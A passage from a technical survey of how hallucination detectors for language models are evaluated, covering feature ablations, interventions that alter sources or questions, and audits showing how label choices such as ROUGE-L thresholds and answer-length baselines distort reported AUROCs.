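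The large loss on OpenR1 has more than one possible cause. The best black-box score there reached 0.688 and the best likelihood score 0.697, but the best score overall reached 0.861, so it must come from a group that neither restricted ensemble had. That group includes measures that combine sampling with token probabilities, and also P(True), which is verifier output. Removing access to token probabilities removes different kinds of signal, so this test cannot separate the contribution of the verifier from that of token likelihood.

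### Evidence scores removed one at a time

The CVS Health detectors use no source text. The detector in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, called EAEV, instead checks the names, numbers and noun phrases in an answer against retrieved passages. For each mention $s$, it selects the most relevant stretch of text $e^*$ and computes three scores:

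- Identity is 1 if either text contains the other, and otherwise depends on how many words they share.
- Semantic alignment is the cosine similarity of their embeddings.
- Consistency is the number of numerical values they share, divided by the number of distinct values in the two texts.

EAEV combines these into a support score, with weights that depend on the type of mention:

$$S_{\mathrm{pos}} = w_I\,\mathrm{Id} + w_S\,\mathrm{Sem} + w_C\,(\mathrm{Con} + b\,A)$$

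$A$ is 1 if the evidence contains key terms from the question, and $b$ is the size of that bonus. $S_{\mathrm{neg}}$ is 1 if a simple pattern check finds a contradiction and 0 otherwise. For numbers, the weights are 0.25 for identity, 0.25 for semantic alignment and 0.50 for consistency. For example, a height that appears word for word in a passage might score 1 for identity, 0.8 for semantic alignment and 1 for consistency, so its support before any bonus would be 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.95.

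The stability test repeats the calculation after each of four changes to the text. The changes remove the strongest stretch of evidence, remove punctuation and capital letters, compress the spacing, or keep only letters and digits. If $r$ is the lowest support after any change, the risk for an entity mentioned once is:

$$\sigma\bigl(S_{\mathrm{neg}} - S_{\mathrm{pos}}\bigr)\,\bigl(1 - \sigma(r)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

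For the height with support 0.95, the risk is 0.08 if the lowest support is 0.90 and 0.12 if it is 0.30. True facts can fail this test, because a correct number found in only one passage may lose most of its support when that passage is removed.

The detector in the experiments is a language model trained on these scores to copy an answer and mark the unsupported entities. In one example, the passages give the height of Masherbrum as 7,821 metres and that of Khunyang Chhish as 7,823, but the answer describes Masherbrum as taller. The detector marks both Masherbrum's name and its height, although the height is correct and the error is in the comparison.

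The ablation uses Llama-2-13B and three datasets, including DelucionQA, which contains questions about car manuals. The results are AUROCs multiplied by 100, and the last column averages the losses on the three datasets.

| Removed | RAGTruth | HotpotQA | DelucionQA | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.89 | 88.12 | 86.65 | – |
| Identity | 84.97 | 86.12 | 84.26 | 2.44 |
| Semantic alignment | 83.81 | 85.40 | 83.08 | 3.46 |
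| Consistency | 85.67 | 83.42 | 81.85 | 3.91 |
| Stability test | 82.49 | 82.30 | 81.73 | 5.38 |

Removing the stability test reduced performance the most on every dataset. The paper reports an average loss of 5.52 points, based on a printed average of 82.03 for this row, but the scores on the three datasets average 82.17. The other effects varied by dataset, with consistency mattering more than semantic alignment on HotpotQA and DelucionQA but less on RAGTruth.

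The stability test recalculates support from the same three scores, so it adds no new source of information. The ablation also removes all four changes together, so the benefit could come from checking whether several passages support a mention or from ignoring incidental differences in punctuation and spacing. Testing the changes separately would distinguish these explanations.

Identity and semantic alignment both measure how closely a mention resembles the evidence, so they may behave like A and B in the invented example. If so, removing only one at a time would underestimate what they contribute together. The paper reports no test that removes both. Each result is the average of three runs, but the paper does not give intervals for the differences or state whether the researchers retrained the model for each row.

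EAEV averaged 87.55, and the strongest alternative, a white-box method called TSV, averaged 84.21. EAEV would fall below TSV without semantic alignment, consistency or the stability test. Semantic entropy averaged 67.26 on the same benchmarks, but the experiments did not test whether adding it would improve EAEV.

### Thirty-one features or four

*BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with 31 features, most of them measures of dispersion. Others compare the model's direct answer with its answer after step-by-step reasoning, or with its answer to a rephrased question. The full version also uses token entropies and the gaps between the logits of the two most likely tokens, which makes it a white-box method, although the paper presents BEACON as a black-box one. The detector needs about 30 generations per question.

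The answers came from Mistral-7B-Instruct on seven datasets. Gradient boosting on all the features averaged an AUROC of 0.81 over five random seeds, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy alone. Bera and colleagues conclude that the combination is essential. Their test of cheaper versions, which removes groups of features, gives a different impression:

| Version | Generations | Features | AUROC |
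|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 30 | 31 | 0.789 |
| Without the features from 20 extra samples | 22 | 27 | 0.785 |
| Also without step-by-step reasoning | 15 | 24 | 0.779 |
| Core semantic features | 10 | 10 | 0.766 |
| Minimal | 5 | 4 | 0.780 |

Four features did almost as well as 31 and better than ten. The scores differ by at most 0.023, while the 95% interval for a single run of the full detector extends from 0.763 to 0.825, so the table provides little evidence that the other 27 features help. It is also unclear how the minimal version works. According to the paper, its four features include both measures of semantic entropy, but one of those measures needs 20 samples and this version calls the model only five times.

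Comparisons with single features can mislead when a feature is scored in the wrong direction. Cluster entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.28, but this becomes 0.72 if higher values are taken to mean a lower risk of hallucination. The classifier can learn that reversal from labelled answers, and cluster entropy was its most important feature. The full detector's advantage over the reversed score is about 0.09, instead of the reported 0.22.

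A larger problem is that the seven datasets have very different error rates, from 27% for BoolQ to 85% for MuSiQue. With the listed rates and dataset sizes, a detector that ignored the answers and used each dataset's error rate as the risk score for its questions would have an AUROC of 0.78 on the pooled data. This is about the same as every version in the table. Bera and colleagues standardise the features within each dataset, which removes differences in average level. But semantic entropy over five samples can take only seven values, and after standardising, those values differ between datasets, so a tree-based classifier could use them to recognise the dataset.

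Results within each dataset avoid this problem. They ranged from 0.54 on BoolQ to 0.75 on TruthfulQA and averaged 0.63, far below the pooled result. An ablation within each dataset would better measure what the features contribute, but the paper reports only a pooled ablation.

### Text, entailment and likelihood, word by word

*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) presents a detector that scores each word of the RAGTruth answers for whether the source supports it. Its 33 features fall into three families. The 20 text features include whether a word and its neighbours occur in the source. Seven NLI features measure whether the source entails or contradicts the sentence. The other six measure token likelihood according to TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model that did not write the answers.

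The best single feature, an NLI score, had an AUROC of 0.64, and TinyLlama's likelihood had 0.55. Logistic regression on all 33 features reached 0.73, and a recurrent network, which reads the whole sequence of words in both directions, averaged 0.84 over ten runs. Adding the NLI and likelihood families to the text features had these effects in a single run:

| Detector | Text features | All features |
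|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.702 | 0.730 |
| Recurrent network | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Transformer | 0.802 | 0.804 |

The same signals look useful in logistic regression and nearly useless in the transformer, so an ablation result applies only to the detector tested. The recurrent network's gain of 0.013 is uncertain because the standard deviation between its runs was 0.007. The text features also compare the answer with the source, so a detector without the NLI family still has information about evidence compatibility.

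Word order had a larger effect than the NLI and likelihood families. When Itkin retrained and tested the recurrent network on words in random order, its AUROC fell from 0.840 to 0.791. Unsupported words tend to occur in runs. In RAGTruth, 90% of the words that follow an unsupported word are also unsupported, compared with 0.6% of those that follow a supported one. A confident prediction for one word can therefore help the detector classify the next.

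Another of Itkin's experiments tests every combination of two groups of signals, so the Shapley values can be calculated exactly. It uses answers by the Llama 2 and Mistral models and adds features from Lookback Lens, a method that measures how much attention a model pays to the source and how much to the text already written. The attention features come from Qwen3-14B. The original 33 features scored 0.819, the attention features 0.838, and both together 0.866. The Shapley values are 0.17 for the original features and 0.19 for attention. Removing the original features lowers the score by only 0.028, and removing attention lowers it by 0.047, because each group can largely make up for the loss of the other.

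Adding information can also make a detector worse. Adding 16,384 values from the answering model's hidden states to the 33 features lowered AUROC from 0.833 to 0.793 for Mistral-7B's answers and from 0.770 to 0.748 for Llama-2-7B's. A network that ignored the extra values would have kept its earlier result, so the drop points to a training problem and doesn't show that the hidden states lack useful information.

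### Dispersion, evidence and a verifier together

None of these studies combines semantic dispersion, evidence compatibility and verifier output, so none of them can isolate the contribution of all three.

| Study | Dispersion | Evidence | Verifier | What the ablation removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchard and Chauhan | Yes | No | Yes | Nothing; compares single scores with the ensemble |
| Chauhan and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Token probabilities, or repeated sampling |
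| *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification* | No | Yes | No | Each evidence score and the stability test |
| Bera and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Groups of features |
| Itkin | No | Yes | No | NLI and likelihood features, or word order |
| Li, Magesh and Veeravalli | Yes | No | No | No score; changes the calibration set |

R2VC, the fact-checking system described earlier, combines repeated sampling with retrieved evidence, but it samples verdicts on a claim instead of answers to a question.

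An experiment on all three signals would need only seven trained detectors, one for each signal, each pair and the full set. Using the same training and test sets for all seven would give leave-one-out losses and exact Shapley values. The compute required therefore does not explain why this evidence is missing, although the answers would need both a source text and labels for factual truth. If the labels recorded only whether the source supports each answer, the evidence score would have an unfair advantage over the other two.

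An ablation experiment should also report results separately for consistent errors, which the model repeats across samples, and varying errors. Suppose 20% of errors are consistent, and the full detector has an AUROC of 0.75 on those and 0.90 on the rest, which gives 0.87 overall. If removing the evidence score lowers the AUROC on consistent errors to 0.50 and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall AUROC falls only to 0.82, even though the detector can no longer distinguish consistent errors from correct answers.

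## Experiments that change the evidence or the question

Unlike an ablation, which removes a signal from the detector, an intervention changes only the detector's input text, such as the source document or the question. If replacing the source with an unrelated one doesn't change the risk score, the detector wasn't using the source, even if its AUROC is high.

### High scores without the evidence

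A checker can rank statements well without using the evidence, because some statements look false on their own. In *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026) cite the finding that models trained on FEVER lost accuracy on a test set where the wording of the claims gave no clue to the labels.

Their own study tests 43 checkers on statements such as "cardiomegaly is absent" (cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart). Each statement comes with the patient's radiology report and up to two cited sentences, mostly from the reference site Radiopaedia. A statement counts as supported only if the report agrees with it and the cited text backs it up.

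One of the checkers is a logistic regression on the words of the statement and the citation. Its input doesn't include the radiology report, yet its AUROC was 0.966 on MIMIC-CXR, a set of reports from one US hospital. That was higher than the AUROC of any of the five general language models (8 to 284 billion parameters) or the seven publicly available checkers, which included MiniCheck.

The make-up of the test set explains most of this result. It has 1,109 supported examples, 845 that the report contradicts, and 2,402 whose citation doesn't support the statement. A checker can identify the last group without reading the report. Among the remaining examples, 79% of the statements that a finding is present match the report, compared with 21% of those that a finding is absent. By these counts, a checker that recognised every bad citation and otherwise ranked "present" above "absent" would have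 an AUROC of 0.94.

### Replacing or removing the citation

The usual test of whether a checker uses its evidence compares its AUROC on the same examples with their original citations, with citations taken from other examples, and with no citations. The labels stay the same, so a checker that relies on the citation should do worse in both altered conditions, and it passes the test if it does.

All the checkers except GREEN passed, even the logistic regression. GREEN compares the statement only with the radiology report. The test changes only the citation, so passing it is not evidence that a checker uses the report.

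Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues therefore add a test in which only the report changes. A patient pair consists of two examples with the same statement and citation, where one patient's report agrees with the statement and the other's contradicts it. The patient pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the supported example gets the higher score, with ties counting as half:

$$\mathrm{PA} = \frac{W + E/2}{N}$$

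Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $W$ is the number in which the supported example scores higher, and $E$ is the number with equal scores. A checker without access to the report gives both examples in a pair the same score, so its accuracy is exactly 0.5. A similar measure for citations compares a supported example with one that has the same report and statement but a citation that does not support the statement.

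| Checkers, on MIMIC-CXR | Report changes | Citation changes |
|---|---|---|
| 11 trained with the study's own method | 0.90–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| 5 general language models | 0.88–0.93 | 0.63–0.83 |
| 7 publicly available checkers | 0.62–0.88 | 0.50–0.69 |

The BRACE training method builds examples of each way a statement can fail, including some where a citation supports the statement but a report contradicts it. Six checkers trained without those contradicted examples also passed the citation test, but their patient pair accuracy was only 0.50 to 0.59.

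The difference matters for statements written by AI. The researchers set each checker's threshold to accept 90% of supported test examples, then applied it to sentences from ReXErr, a set of reports with errors inserted by a language model. The BRACE-trained checkers accepted an average of 24% of the statements that the report contradicted. Four of the six checkers trained without contradicted examples accepted 83%. (The other two had no comparable threshold.)

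The general language models had the opposite weakness. When the report agreed with a statement but the citation didn't support it, they accepted 83% of statements, compared with 17% for the BRACE-trained checkers. The prompt for the general models required both sources to support the statement. These models answered without reasoning first, so a different prompt might give better results.

Some of the supporting citations are doubtful. Two radiologists reviewed 43 combinations of a Radiopaedia sentence and a finding used as support, and they agreed that the sentence supported the statement in only 19% of them. When the researchers kept only confirmed support, the BRACE-trained checkers still had higher patient pair accuracy on four of the five test sets than checkers trained without contradicted examples.

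### The best AUROC possible without the report

The study also calculates the highest AUROC that any checker could reach without access to the report. Such a checker must give the same score to all examples that share a citation and a statement. Its AUROC is highest when it scores each group by the proportion of supported examples in it.

Suppose one group has three supported examples and one contradicted, and another has one supported and three contradicted. The scores are 0.75 and 0.25. Of the 16 possible pairs of a supported and a contradicted example, nine are in the right order, six are tied and one is in the wrong order. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (9 + 3)/16 = 0.75. No other scores for the two groups give a higher AUROC, because ranking the group with the larger supported share first always gets at least as many pairs right as the reverse order. With more groups, the same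 argument applies to any two of them.

If each combination of citation and statement always has the same label, the limit is 1.000, and a checker could learn the training data perfectly without using the report. This was true of all four training sets without contradicted examples. The limit was still 0.995 for the BRACE training set, so the limit can identify a training set that can be learned without the report, but it can't predict whether a checker will learn to use the report.

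An AUROC above the limit on the same examples proves that a checker uses the report. All the BRACE-trained checkers exceeded it on all five test sets, which came from the United States and Spain. A lower AUROC is inconclusive. The researchers built a similar checker for food allergens, with recipes in place of radiology reports. Its AUROC of 0.934 was below the limit of 0.968, but it ranked 79% of recipe pairs correctly, which would be impossible without using the recipes.

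### Removing the source to score a sentence

Removing evidence can also serve as a detection method. In *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, Bouke (2026) measures how much less probable each sentence of a finished answer becomes when the source text is missing. A separate open model, the scorer, computes the probabilities, so the model that wrote the answer can be a black box. For a sentence of $T$ tokens, the score is the average change in log-probability per token:

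$$\mathrm{gap} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{a_t}{b_t}$$

Here $a_t$ is the probability of token $t$ with the source in the prompt, and $b_t$ is its probability without the source. Suppose a five-token sentence gives the year a clinic opened, and only the year's probability depends on the source. If that probability is 0.80 with the source and 0.02 without it, the gap is 0.74. For an invented year with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02, the gap is 0.08. A small gap counts as a sign that the sentence is unsupported.

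A second measure splits the source into five chunks, removes each in turn and records the largest drop in probability. The chunk whose removal causes this drop is a candidate for the supporting passage. Three annotators judged that this chunk fully or partly supported 82.5% of 120 supported sentences.

Earlier methods applied the same comparison to whole answers. With Qwen2.5-14B as the scorer, sentence-level gaps ranked unsupported sentences better than answer-level gaps did on all three of Bouke's datasets. They also helped identify answers with at least one unsupported sentence. On RAGTruth, the lowest sentence gap in an answer had an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.74 for the average gap.

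The following table gives sentence-level AUROCs with the same scorer. TofuEval contains meeting summaries, and RAGBench contains short answers to questions. The combined version adds the chunk measures, perplexity and sentence length, and must be trained on labelled examples. AlignScore is another model trained to check support, and the judge is a prompted 14-billion-parameter model.

| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
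|---|---|---|---|
| Gap alone | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Combined version | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Language model judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

Bouke attributes the low RAGBench scores to answers that the scorer gives a high probability even without the source. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.95 with the source and 0.93 without it, the gap is close to zero even though the source supports the answer. This is plausible, but about a quarter of the RAGBench cases also had truncated source text, which could weaken the signal too. The combined version scored 0.80 on RAGTruth's questions, so the question-and-answer format isn't the cause.

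The gap's main advantage is that it needs little computation. With a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer, it reached 0.717 on RAGTruth using about one forty-seventh of the judge's computation. The combined version with the larger scorer is harder to justify when MiniCheck is available, because it needs about 25 times as much computation as MiniCheck and ranks sentences less accurately.

Adding the sensitivity measures to other checkers helped only the weaker ones. On RAGTruth, they raised an NLI model's score from 0.721 to 0.793, and MiniCheck's from 0.792 to 0.832 when it read the source one chunk at a time. When MiniCheck read the whole source, it scored 0.831 without the measures, and adding them made no difference. They lowered the judge's score from 0.853 to 0.844, a difference within the margin of error.

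The gap measures whether the scorer's prediction depends on the source, which can differ from whether the source supports the sentence. An invented detail that fits the topic may become less probable when the source is removed. The probability of a supported sentence may barely change when one chunk is removed if another chunk repeats the same fact.

### Removing parts of the question

When a model answers from memory, there is no source to remove, but researchers can still change the question. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) study questions that ask a model to choose between two people in *When the Wrong Key Wins*. One question asks whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars. The model picks Clapton, although he was associated with the All-Stars. They propose that the record label is more strongly linked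 to Clapton in the training data, and that this link outweighs the other clue.

The method measures how strongly the model prefers its chosen answer $y_c$ to the alternative $y_a$, and how much that preference depends on each two-word span $s$ of the question $x$:

$$m(x) = \ell(y_c \mid x) - \ell(y_a \mid x), \qquad u_s = m(x) - m(x \setminus s)$$

Here $\ell$ is the length-normalised log-likelihood. To neutralise a span, the researchers replace its token vectors with the average vector of the model's vocabulary. They then delete the most influential span from the text and repeat the whole test on what remains.

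Two of the paper's examples show why the second round might help. In one, the model wrongly preferred Peter Higgs to Stephen Hawking by 0.67, and removing "received an honorary doctorate" made it prefer Hawking by 0.33. In the other, the model correctly preferred Shinya Yamanaka by 1.63, and removing a phrase about the Canada Gairdner award reduced the margin to 0.01. The correct answer lost more support, so the size of the change alone doesn't identify the error, but only the wrong preference reversed.

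A controlled test supports this explanation. The researchers selected 91 wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B to questions containing two phrases with strong, opposite effects. Neutralising the phrase that favoured the wrong answer raised the share of correct answers from 38% to 52%, while neutralising a random span of the same length left it at 38%. Neutralising the phrase that favoured the right answer lowered the share to 15%. Because the researchers selected questions with such conflicts, the test doesn't show how many errors have this cause.

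The detector is a classifier trained on labelled answers. It uses the effects of each removal and the model's hidden states, which makes it a white-box method. The next table gives AUROCs for answers by Llama-3.1-8B. The first ScientistQA column covers only questions where a separate test indicated that the model knew the relevant facts.

| Method | ScientistQA, facts known | ScientistQA, all | TriviaQA | DROP | GSM8K |
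|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question perturbation | 0.910 | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.919 | 0.747 |
| MiniCheck, chosen answer only | 0.717 | 0.809 | 0.658 | 0.604 | 0.558 |
| MiniCheck, both answers compared | 0.926 | 0.987 | 0.823 | 0.526 | 0.506 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.518 | 0.528 | 0.708 | 0.752 | 0.503 |

MiniCheck scored 0.926 and 0.987 on ScientistQA, higher than the perturbation method, but it received full profiles of the scientists after the model had answered, whereas the perturbation method had only the question and the two candidate answers. Tong, Bai and colleagues don't treat the two methods as direct competitors. They recommend checking the evidence directly when a reliable source is available, and present perturbation as an option when there is none.

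That option still depends on having a plausible alternative answer. Without one, the AUROC for known facts fell from 0.90 to 0.87 with Llama and from 0.86 to 0.76 with Qwen2.5-7B. The Llama figure comes from a slightly different set of questions than the one used in the table.

Perturbation also accounts for less of the result than a reader might infer from the table. Llama's hidden states from the unaltered question already gave an AUROC of 0.894 on the known facts, and adding the changes in those states caused by perturbation raised it to 0.910. The gain was larger for Qwen, from 0.762 to 0.853. The best evidence for perturbation comes from training the classifier on scientists and testing it on athletes, musicians and buildings, where adding the changes raised Qwen's AUROC from 0.627 to 0.829.

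### What interventions add to ablation

An ablation measures how well a detector can do without an input, usually after retraining, so it may not show what the input does in the detector people use. In the chest X-ray study, the logistic regression without the radiology report had an AUROC only about 0.02 below those of the BRACE-trained checkers, but it accepted 65% of the contradicted ReXErr statements, while they accepted 24%. This is not a strict ablation, because the two kinds of checker differ in more than their access to the report, but the patient pairs show directly that the BRACE-trained checkers respond to the report.

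Interventions can also reveal reactions that a detector should not have. The researchers replaced a patient's report with another that gave the same result for the finding in question, so the correct verdict did not change. The general language models still changed 19% to 28% of their decisions, and the BRACE-trained checkers changed 5% to 10%. A large response to an input therefore does not by itself show that a detector uses the input correctly. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification*, described earlier, includes a detector's response to altered evidence in its risk score, so that part of the score cannot by itself show whether the detector used the evidence correctly.

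The main weakness of interventions is that the altered text may be unlike anything the detector processes in normal use. Eight of the 11 BRACE-trained checkers accepted most supported statements when the citation was missing, although all 11 rejected nearly every statement whose citation did not support it. Their training data always included a citation, so the empty field was unfamiliar, and their response to it is weak evidence of how they handle a bad citation. Deleting words can make a question ungrammatical, and an average token vector doesn't correspond to any word a user could type. Removing a chunk of source text also shortens the input and shifts the position of everything after it.

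Patient pairs largely avoid this problem because they exchange one real report for another, but their statements follow a fixed template. Across the 43 checkers, those with higher patient pair accuracy tended to accept fewer contradicted ReXErr statements. The rank correlation was −0.83 when these statements followed the template, but only −0.43 with the original sentences.

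## Audits of the labels and baselines behind reported results

An audit can keep a detector's scores and change the labels that mark which answers are wrong, whereas an intervention changes the detector's input and keeps the labels. An audit can also compare the detector with a trivial baseline, such as the number of words in the answer.

### From a reference answer to a label

Question-answering datasets usually supply a short reference answer, and someone or something must decide whether the model's answer matches it. The cheapest method counts shared words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $L$ words, the answer $n$ and the reference $m$, then:

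$$\mathrm{precision} = \frac{L}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{recall} = \frac{L}{m}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2L}{n+m}$$

Many studies count an answer as correct if its $F_1$ against the reference answer reaches 0.3 or 0.5. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference is "1813", and the model replies with a 12-word sentence that names Jane Austen and gives 1813 as the year of publication. $F_1$ is 2/13, or 0.15, so the rule marks a correct answer as a hallucination. With a one-word reference and a threshold of 0.3, every answer longer than five words fails. The rule can also accept a wrong answer, since "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

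A second method compares embeddings of the answer and the reference, and accepts the answer if their similarity reaches a threshold, often 0.9. A third uses a language model, called a judge, to compare the two texts. Unlike a verifier, the judge is given the reference. The most expensive method is to have people judge the answers.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, compared seven automatic methods with human labels for 450 answers, each labelled by four people. A prompted judge (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to compare texts, agreed best with the annotators. ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1 came next. Recall doesn't penalise long answers, but it would also accept "1811, 1812 or 1813" when only one of those years is correct. The results for $F_1$ and embedding similarity depended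 heavily on the threshold. A bad choice gave nearly every answer the same label, and the best threshold differed between datasets.

### Random errors and shared errors

Wrong labels do not always favour one detector over another. Let $a$ be the share of answers labelled correct that are really wrong, and $b$ the share labelled wrong that are really correct. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, then:

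$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{measured}} = 0.5 + (1-a-b)\,(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{true}} - 0.5)$$

With $a = b = 0.1$, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. Every detector's AUROC moves towards 0.5 in the same proportion, so the detectors' order stays the same apart from chance variation.

The ranking of detectors can change when the same property affects both the labels and the scores. For example, ROUGE-L's $F_1$ marks long correct answers as wrong, and the probability of a whole answer falls as the answer gets longer. A detector based on that probability is then scored as right when it flags those correct answers. Santilli and colleagues prove that any such shared bias distorts AUROC, and they tested for it across eight detectors, four models and four datasets. The ranks of sequence probability, perplexity and classifiers trained on hidden states changed greatly with the labelling method. Scores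 that only measured answer length were competitive under word-overlap and embedding labels, but ranked last when a judge assigned the labels.

### The same answers under two sets of labels

Janiak and colleagues labelled answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct twice, once using ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and once using GPT-4o mini as a judge. The 11,602 questions came from NQ-Open (Google searches), TriviaQA and SQuAD, and the prompts contained no supporting passages. They labelled one low-temperature answer per question from each model and generated ten more at a temperature of 1.0 for the detectors that need samples.

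Three people also judged 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. The precision, recall and agreement figures in the paper fit a sample of 70 hallucinations and 130 correct answers:

| Labels | Precision | Recall | Hallucinations found | Correct answers marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.401 | 0.957 | 67 of 70 | 100 of 130 |
| Judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 67 of 70 | 24 of 130 |

According to one passage in the paper, ROUGE has high precision but misses many hallucinations. The table and the abstract contradict this. ROUGE-L found almost every hallucination but also labeled correct answers as hallucinations.

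The figure of 0.401 probably understates precision on ordinary answers, because the researchers selected cases where the two methods disagreed. An appendix implies that the methods disagreed on all 200 cases, but this is impossible because each flagged at least 64 of the same 70 hallucinations. Measured against the judge's labels on all three datasets, ROUGE-L's precision was 0.63 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama.

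The choice of labels also changes how accurate the models appear. Without examples in the prompt, Mistral answered 7.8% of the NQ-Open questions correctly according to ROUGE-L and 39.0% according to the judge. Adding five examples of short answers to the prompt brought the two figures closer together, to 20.9% and 35.8%, partly because Mistral's answers then looked more like the references.

The next table gives AUROCs for prompts without examples, averaged over the three datasets. EigenScore measures how much the hidden states of sampled answers differ, while eRank and LogDet measure the spread of hidden states within a single answer.

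| Score | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

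Of the six detectors, perplexity had the largest fall in AUROC on a single dataset, from 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral on NQ-Open. The paper calls this a drop of 45.9%, but the fall is 31% when divided by the original value rather than the lower one. For Llama on the same dataset, perplexity barely changed, from 0.709 to 0.700. Semantic entropy changed less than most scores, falling by 0.07 on average for Mistral and rising by 0.01 for Llama.

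Perplexity's high starting value should also be treated with caution. None of the paper's 216 AUROCs is below 0.5, although several are very close to it, so the researchers may have reversed any score whose AUROC fell below 0.5. Mistral's longer answers tended to have lower perplexity (a correlation of −0.42), and ROUGE-L tends to mark longer answers as wrong. Together, these effects should push perplexity's AUROC below 0.5, as in the 0.32 that Qiao and colleagues report for CoQA. If the researchers did reverse it, the 0.852 describes a detector that flags the answers with the lowest perplexity.

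Replacing ROUGE-L with another automatic metric would not necessarily solve the problem. Janiak and colleagues also tested BLEU, BERTScore, SummaC and UniEval, which use word overlap, embeddings or trained models. When the prompt contained no examples, the raw ROUGE-L score was better than any of them at separating answers the judge marked correct from those it marked incorrect, with an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral. Much of the problem therefore comes from the fixed threshold applied to the ROUGE-L score.

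### Answer length as a detector

Under ROUGE-L labels, the length of Mistral's answer detected hallucinations better than all six methods. Under the judge's labels, length lost most of that advantage but still did better than chance. With examples in the prompt, the average length of Mistral's ten samples had an AUROC of 0.713, close to semantic entropy's 0.732 and above perplexity's 0.635. For Llama, the corresponding figures were 0.721, 0.773 and 0.784.

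Wrong answers tended to be longer, perhaps because a model adds explanation to support a mistake, or because one error leads to others. Refusals may also contribute, since answers the judge labeled "refuse" counted as hallucinations, and a sentence declining to answer is usually longer than a name or date. Llama refused 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions when the prompt included examples. But refusals can't explain the whole effect, because Mistral refused only 11 of 3,842 TriviaQA questions in that setting, and average length still reached 0.750.

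Some detectors may owe part of their performance to answer length. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. A high correlation makes length a necessary baseline, though it doesn't prove that a detector measures nothing else.

A repetition experiment tested the effect of length on the results more directly. The researchers duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds words but no facts. AUROC under ROUGE-L labels then rose on every dataset:

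| Dataset | Original answers | One repetition | Two repetitions | Four repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

Repetition alone can change an answer's label. "Published in 1813" has an $F_1$ of 0.50 against the reference answer "1813", but the same phrase repeated once has an $F_1$ of 0.29 and is marked incorrect. The paper does not name the detector used in this experiment. The starting values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match those of perplexity, but the SQuAD value does not.

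The two audits got different results for length under judge labels. Length came last in the tests by Santilli and colleagues, but beat several established detectors in those by Janiak and colleagues. The audits used different models, prompts and judges, so each study needs its own length baseline.

### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

OpenHalDet, the June 2026 benchmark by Li and colleagues, holds the prompts, answers and data splits fixed. GPT-4o mini acts as judge and labels every answer, using the references and any known wrong answers. Detectors that compare samples all receive the same five. The main results cover 17 datasets and four models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

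The following AUROCs are averages over the four models. Self-evaluation is a form of P(True), in which the model rates its own answer. SelfCheckGPT appears in two versions, one using NLI and the other using BERTScore, an embedding-based measure. MIND is a classifier trained on hidden states, using 60% of each dataset's labelled answers.

| Task | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT, NLI | SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | Self-evaluation | Perplexity | MIND |
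|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Retrieved passages | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Summarisation | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Scientific theorems | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Code | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
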